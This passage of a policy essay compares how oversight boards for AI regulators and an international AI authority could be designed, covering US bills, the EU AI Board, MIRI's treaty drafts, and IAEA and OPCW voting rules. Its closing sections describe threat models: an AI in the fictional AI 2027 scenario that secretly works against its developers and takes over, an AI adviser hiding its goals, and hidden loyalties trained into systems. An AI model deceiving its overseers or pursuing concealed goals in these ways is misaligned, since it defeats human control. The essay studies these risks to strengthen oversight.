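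In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokerage regulator. Clayton, a former SEC chair, has also pointed to the SEC's methods as a model for managing AI risk. An industry body can offer competitive salaries and update technical standards quickly. To copy FINRA fully, though, the AI body would also need a government overseer as strong as the SEC, with power over its rules and leaders, to correct industry capture.

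Such a body would also face the problems that Nguyen and colleagues raise: public members with conflicts of interest, industry funding, withheld access, scarce experts and excessive secrecy. The FRONTIER Act would address some of these by making access a legal duty and requiring assessors to disclose their funding and prove their independence before they got a licence. It does less about the shortage of experts. Assessors could subcontract specialised parts of their work, but the subcontractors would come from the same small pool.

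### The EU's AI Board

The EU already has a board, though a weak one. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes the European Commission the regulator of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission regulates them through its AI Office, which is not a separate agency. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, fine the company and require it to restrict or withdraw the model.

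The European Artificial Intelligence Board works alongside the AI Office. Each member state sends one representative for a three-year term, renewable once, and one of the representatives chairs the Board. The Commission cannot dismiss them. The Board can issue opinions on its own initiative and advises the Commission on how to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, but it cannot cancel or delay a decision.

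The AI Office attends the Board's meetings without a vote, but it provides the Board's secretariat and prepares its agenda. The Office therefore helps decide what the Board discusses and supplies the staff who write its papers, even though the Board might need to criticise it. This need not cause agency capture, because each representative can draw on experts from a national authority, but small countries with few AI specialists would depend more on the Office.

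The scientific panel is a second source of information. The Commission chooses its members, who must be independent of AI companies. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. The Commission does not have to act on the alert. If it decides to investigate, it must first inform the Board, and it must consult the Board before testing the model.

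The EU's AI Board has much less power than the European Data Protection Board, although representatives of national authorities sit on both. The AI Board advises the Commission, the regulator that makes the final decision when national authorities disagree about action against an AI system.

One reason may be that the two boards deal with different problems. The data protection board stops a company from benefiting when its home country enforces the law weakly. That problem doesn't arise for general-purpose models, because the Commission is their only regulator and a company cannot choose a more lenient one elsewhere in the EU. But this also means that no other authority can take over a case if the Commission is too lenient. The EU's courts can review the Commission's fines, but they are less likely to hear a case about a fine it never imposed.

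### The plans compared

The table compares five arrangements. For the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act it follows the sponsors' summary, which leaves several details open.

| | Super Intelligence Force | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Jay Clayton | Not specified | No board, but an Under Secretary runs the system | No board, but Commerce writes the rules and the NSA reviews models | A member state's representative |
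| Members | Senior officials, with some outside participants | AI experts | Expert panels that advise on assessors' licences | None | One representative per member state |
| Removal | The President can dismiss nearly all of them | Not specified | The Commerce Secretary can normally dismiss the Under Secretary | The President controls both agencies | The Commission cannot dismiss members |
| Review of the regulator's budget | None | None | None | None | None |
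| Veto over the regulator | None | None | None | None | None |
| Information | What agencies and companies provide | The agency monitors AI systems, but the board has no stated right to the results | Assessors see companies' unredacted records | The NSA sees the model, safety tests and deployment plans | The AI Office prepares the Board's agenda, and the scientific panel can send alerts |
| Default rule | Nothing changes unless someone acts on the report | Advanced development stays paused | A model stays in use unless the Secretary stops it, and orders expire | A company may release its model if the review is late | A model stays in use unless the Commission acts |

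The expert boards and panels in the table can only advise. The FRONTIER Act has the strongest checks on a regulator, but they come from the courts, the expiry of emergency orders and the state attorneys general. The American AI Security Act checks the NSA with a deadline, which does not correct a careless review that the agency finishes on time.

Members of the Super Intelligence Force run powerful agencies but depend on the President, whereas members of the EU's Board do not depend on the Commission but have no power over it. An effective overseer would need members who are as secure as the Board's and have some of the power that the Force's members have.

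None of the five plans gives a board any say over the regulator's budget, although a regulator may miss its deadlines if it has too few skilled reviewers. A board could judge whether the NSA had enough staff for its reviews more easily than ONDCP can judge drug budgets, because the board could compare the number of models submitted with the number reviewed in time.

### The case against a strong board

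A board with a veto would slow the regulator. If a board had 45 days to consider each NSA review, as the Financial Stability Oversight Council does for a petition against a CFPB rule, the longest wait for a release would rise from 60 days to 105. Companies would face this delay for safe models as well as dangerous ones, and foreign competitors might not face it. A board could reduce the delay by examining only a sample of reviews and those on which the NSA's staff had disagreed.

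A board could also make it harder to know whom to blame. If a regulator and its board both approve a model that later causes a disaster, each can blame the other. Chief Justice Roberts raised a similar objection to independent commissions. The law can limit this problem by leaving the decision with the regulator and making the board publish any objection with a date and reasons, so that voters and courts can see who knew what.

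A board's delay matters most in an emergency. Suppose a board takes ten days to approve an order to shut down a dangerous model, and the model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each day it runs. The chance of a catastrophe during the review is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. If the Commerce Secretary can act at once and the board reviews the order afterwards, a mistaken order leaves users without the model for ten days. For most uses that is a much smaller loss, though a hospital or power company that relied on the model could suffer serious harm.

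This is a reason to let one official act first, as the FRONTIER Act does. A strong board could still review a provisional order during its 45 days and decide whether a longer one was justified. Congress would have to decide what happens to the order if the board lacks a quorum. The company would benefit from empty seats if the order expired, and a Secretary who wanted to punish the company for political reasons would benefit if it continued.

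The objection about speed also applies only to a board that can block action. A board could instead have the power to require a decision from the Secretary after an assessor reports an imminent danger. This would add no delay, since the Secretary would otherwise not be acting. The European Data Protection Board has shown that a board can force a reluctant regulator to act, although its procedure takes far longer than an AI emergency would allow.

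### What the new Congress could change

Any of these American bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats plan many new bills on AI and data centres once they control both houses, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

Democrats will still need Republican votes. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which is 31 and 11 more than they have. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* therefore predicts that the filibuster will favour bills with support from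 both parties, such as the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

That support may not last. Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act in November and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would let states keep stricter rules, which would strengthen the check that state officials provide. It would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new ones with little human involvement. These changes could win over Democrats who opposed the limits on state laws but lose Republican votes that the bill needs.

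Other Democrats want a different kind of regulator. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has called for independent audits before release and enforceable standards from the government's standards institute. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, wants an independent technical agency with powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably could not protect the head of such an agency from dismissal, so its independence would have to come from something else, such as its own income or a role for the states.

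Congress can strengthen its own oversight without the President's signature. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, but the request is not legally binding. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus that plans to assess AI incidents quickly, but it will rely on its members' contacts in industry and government. From January, committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. The House could also create a select committee on AI by its own vote. The House would need to give other committees the same evidence and limit how long members could serve to avoid repeating the history of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

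## Boards in plans for an international AI authority or a single AI project

A national regulator can stop a company in its own country, but foreign rivals can carry on. Some researchers therefore want an international authority that could halt dangerous AI work everywhere. Others expect a government to gather the most advanced work into one project under its control. Either body would be far more powerful than any regulator proposed in the bills before Congress, so its board's mistakes would be harder to correct.

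### The draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superhuman AI built with present methods would probably cause a catastrophe, has published a detailed plan for an international authority. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need permission. Countries would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored buildings.

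A Coalition Technical Body would track the chips, monitor permitted training, and propose changes to the limits. Its Director-General would serve a four-year term, renewable once. An Executive Council would appoint the Director-General, set policy and the budget, and supervise the technical body.

MIRI's plan has changed since its first version. *Article III*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a more conventional international agency with a 15-member council. The table compares the two versions.

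| | Earlier treaty | Agreement of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries | The United States and China, with others possible later |
| Approving an inspection | Majority | Both countries |
| Appointing or recalling the Director-General | Two thirds | Both countries |
| Role of other countries | They elect ten council members, set policy and adopt the budget | They can suggest amendments, join some debates by invitation and attend a review every three years |
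| Who pays | All parties | Council members |

In the earlier version, the five great powers had permanent seats but no veto. If all 15 members voted, recalling a Director-General took ten votes, so six members could block it. In the later version, either country can stop the other from dismissing a Director-General. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the rule that Council decisions must be unanimous.

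Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council by arguing that no agreement can work without the United States and China, and that fewer members can change the rules faster. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, describes its text as illustrative and its drafters as neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

### What one country could block

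Under the later version, a country on the Council could veto an inspection of its own territory. If American intelligence found signs of a secret training run in China, an inspection could happen only if China approved it and the inspectors. Once the Council had called for an inspection, the country would have to give access within 24 hours.

The agreement has the opposite default for training runs that need permission. A run cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing, so a single refusal stops training that a country has declared. A single refusal also stops an inspection for hidden training, which makes the veto most useful to a country that cheats.

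The vetoes also weaken emergency measures. The technical body can pause a training run if it sees worrying abilities, but each Council member can veto its decisions, so the country hosting the run could apparently cancel the pause. The Director-General can change the training limits immediately when waiting would be dangerous, but the change expires after 30 days unless both countries approve it.

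The Council also decides whether a country has broken the agreement, and the text does not exclude the accused country from that decision. The same problem arises with "Protective Actions". As a last resort, a country with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage or bomb the facilities involved without the Council's prior permission. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but if the attacker were a member, it could block a finding that the attack was disproportionate.

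Scher and colleagues rely on other safeguards to restrain the two leading countries. Each would use its own intelligence services to check on the other, and the technical body would have to share all its information with both. Countries would also offer asylum to whistleblowers. These measures could expose a violation even if the Council was deadlocked, but the country that discovered it might have to choose between diplomatic pressure, sanctions, withdrawal and force.

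Most other countries could raise a dispute or request an inspection, but could not vote on either. A few could put pressure on the leading members through the chip supply. MIRI notes that ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines used to manufacture most AI chips. The agreement allows the Council to admit countries with this kind of leverage. If the Netherlands had a seat, it could vote on inspections, but it would also be one more country able to block them under the consensus rule.

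### A nuclear board without vetoes

Scher and colleagues say they modelled their Council on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, but the voting rules are very different. According to the NPT Briefing Book's *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), each member of the IAEA's Board of Governors has one vote and none has a veto. The budget needs two thirds of those present and voting, and most other decisions need a simple majority. The board has 35 members and a quorum of two thirds, so at least 24 must attend. If only 24 attend and all vote, 13 can decide most questions.

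The IAEA gives powerful countries regular seats on its Board instead of vetoes. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the leading country in any region that those ten leave out. A conference of all members elects the other 22 for two-year terms. An AI authority could likewise guarantee seats to the countries with the most advanced AI without letting any one of them block an inspection.

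The IAEA's staff also have more protection from national governments. The Board controls the Director General, but neither the Director General nor the staff may take instructions from outside the agency. Under MIRI's agreement, the inspectors who approve training runs would represent the American and Chinese governments. Each government would trust its own inspectors more, but either could order its own to refuse a harmless run as a bargaining tactic.

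The IAEA's history suggests that an AI authority should settle who gets a seat before it begins work. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces seven decades of negotiations over membership of the IAEA's Board. The Board grew from 23 seats to 35, but an amendment negotiated by 1999 had still not taken effect in 2026. Twelve member states belonged to none of the regional groups, so they could not join the Board.

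Even a board without vetoes cannot prevent its members or others from using force. In June 2026 the IAEA's head told its Board that the conflict threatening nuclear facilities in Iran and the Gulf had harmed the nuclear safeguards system (IAEA 2026). MIRI's agreement could face a similar problem if an attack on one country's data centres made others less willing to admit inspectors.

### Inspections that go ahead by default

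The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a stronger inspection rule than either version of MIRI's plan. Its Executive Council has 41 members, who rotate every two years, and normally needs a two-thirds vote on matters of substance, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council*. But a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of one country at another's request, does not need the Council's approval.

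Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, preparations for an inspection begin as soon as a request meets the formal requirements. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three quarters of all its members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the country that made the request nor the one it accused may take part in the decision.

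If both countries sit on the Council, 39 of its 41 members can vote. If an inspection needed approval from two thirds of the full Council, or 28 votes, any 12 of those 39 could block it by voting no, abstaining or staying away. Under the actual rule, the accused country needs 31 members to vote to stop the inspection.

| Council and rule | When the inspection goes ahead | Members needed to block it |
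|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement, two members | Both approve | 1, possibly the accused country |
| MIRI's earlier treaty, all 15 voting | At least 8 approve | 8 |
| Chemical weapons council, if approval took two thirds | At least 28 approve | 12 of the 39 who can vote |
| Chemical weapons council, actual rule | Unless 31 vote to stop it | 31 of the 39 who can vote |

Reversing the default also means that abstentions help an inspection go ahead. If the Council had to approve inspections, countries that wanted to avoid offending anyone could protect the accused by abstaining. The difference could matter a great deal, because FDD (2021), a Washington think tank, classed 38 of the organisation's member states as frequent abstainers.

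Whether abstentions count can decide a vote. When the conference of all OPCW members voted on sanctioning Syria, 87 countries voted in favour, 15 voted against and 34 abstained, according to The Trench. The conference needs two thirds of those voting yes or no, so the measure passed with 85 per cent. If abstentions had counted in the total, support would have been 64 per cent and the measure would have failed.

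MIRI could change its proposed agreement so that an inspection goes ahead unless both countries vote to stop it. Neither country could then block an inspection on its own, and the Council would not need more members. The accused country could still reject every proposed inspector, but the two countries could prevent this by agreeing on a list of inspectors in advance. Either country might also use inspections to look for military or commercial secrets. The agreement already limits this risk by capping inspections at 20 a year in each country and restricting what inspectors may report.

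The convention is evidence that great powers do not always insist on a veto. The United States and China have accepted its inspection rule, and both sat on the OPCW's Council in 2024 and 2025. But they may consider frontier AI much more important to their security than chemical plants, and the rule helps only if a country requests an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) relays a question from Paul Walker, an environmental security expert, about why the United States launched missiles at Syrian sites in 2018 instead of requesting one. Officials and analysts have warned that the procedure could lose credibility if countries never use it.

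### Speed and secrecy

The existing boards meet too rarely to manage an AI emergency through their ordinary sessions. The nuclear board generally meets five times a year, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors*. The chemical weapons council holds three regular sessions a year, though it can also call special meetings. Under MIRI's agreement, a country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Director-General's temporary powers would allow a faster response, but they would also make it more important to choose that official well and be able to remove them.

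Secrecy may be a bigger problem than slow meetings. Countries that share intelligence often forbid the recipient from passing it on without permission, and Scher and colleagues note that this can apply even to sharing it with oversight bodies. Council members could then have to vote on an inspection without seeing the evidence for it. Letting inspections go ahead by default partly avoids this, because the country requesting one does not have to convince a majority.

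### OpenAI's proposal for a global body

In May 2026 OpenAI supported creating a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policies on high-risk uses of AI, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The article describes no voting rules and no power to inspect a laboratory or stop a training run.

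Without such powers, the body could do little to restrain the United States. If an American official chaired it and controlled the agenda, China and smaller members might struggle even to start a discussion of an American model. The body would be a better check if any member could put an incident on the agenda and request an inspection, and if its staff did not take instructions from governments. The United States might refuse to join on those terms, but a body it could always overrule would mainly restrain other countries.

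OpenAI would also have a stake in the result, because the benchmarks would presumably cover its own models. That does not make the proposal bad, but it is a reason for governments to write the body's voting and access rules themselves, since companies could gain as much from weak rules as from friendly members.

### The oversight committee in AI 2027

Scher and colleagues suggest that one possible condition for lifting their proposed international restrictions is a single, globally monitored project that develops AI cautiously. A government could also create a national project without a treaty, by taking over a leading company or partnering with one.

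*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, imagines an oversight board for a single AI project. After a whistleblower reveals that a leading American company's newest AI system may be working against its developers, the government creates an oversight committee of company leaders and officials. The committee must decide whether to keep using the system, with a Chinese rival about two months behind.

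In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee votes six to four to continue with quick fixes, and the AI eventually takes over. In the other, it votes eight to two to restrict the system and investigate, and humans keep control. The story shows how much could depend on a few people and on what happens by default when a vote falls short, though it is not evidence about how a real committee would vote. If work had to stop unless seven of the ten members approved it, the six votes to continue would not have been enough. But if seven votes were needed to stop, work would have continued even with six members voting against it.

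The committee's membership is also a weakness. The company's leaders help supervise their own project, which creates a risk of agency capture. The government members presumably answer to the president, who could use them for political capture. Members from Congress or from outside the government would have other loyalties, but they would be a useful check only if they could see the same evidence and report abuses to somebody outside the project.

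### When the committee is the danger

An ordinary agency captures a board by persuading its members or giving them favours. Members of a committee that controls the most capable AI systems could be corrupted without outside influence, because they could use the systems to gain power for themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, explains why this could be easier than past seizures of power. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do those people's work, a small group would need much less help.

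Scher and colleagues have a similar worry about private companies, where they think control of superintelligence might rest with "perhaps 1-10 individuals" on the current path. A government committee of ten would not necessarily solve this. If six members could direct the AI systems by majority vote, they could use them against the other four, and then against Congress and the courts. A higher voting threshold would help only if the systems followed the committee's rules. It would not help if one member or engineer could secretly change the systems' instructions.

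Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and that outsiders check the systems for secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes a system serve a particular person. They also suggest giving several institutions access to the strongest systems, so that no small group has an exclusive advantage. Governments, they argue, should strengthen independent oversight of the projects and set rules for their own use of AI.

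The committee would be able to undo some of these safeguards. For example, if it could retrain a system, it could remove the rule against helping with a coup. A law could require outside approval for changes to that rule, and give independent auditors access to training records and to the model in use. The auditors would also need security clearances that the project could not revoke.

Wider access could also let Congress and the courts check the project's claims using AI systems as capable as its own. But each additional user might misuse a system, and each additional copy might be stolen. A government could reduce the risk of theft by letting outside institutions use the systems on secure computers without giving them copies. If it does, the project should not be able to cut off their access because it dislikes their questions.

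Secrecy would make these outside checks harder. Like the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, an AI committee could have information that most legislators could not see. A legislature could reserve some seats for members who rotate regularly and give a separate court or committee the right to receive dissents, even when they contain classified information.

If AI systems make thousands of research decisions a day, a committee that meets weekly cannot review each one. It would have to set limits in advance and let inspectors stop work that exceeds them. Any pause might help a foreign rival, so its members would face pressure to raise the limits or to treat the inspectors' warnings as false alarms.

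The committee may also depend on the project's own AI for advice about whether that AI is safe. In one ending of *AI 2027*, work continues and officials come to trust an AI adviser that is secretly pursuing its own goals. To guard against this, committee members could also consult human experts, an older model or a system from another developer. But an older model may miss what a newer one is hiding, and systems with similar training may share its faults. The committee could agree beforehand that work will stop if these advisers disagree about a serious danger, and that the project's newest system will have no part in deciding when work resumes.
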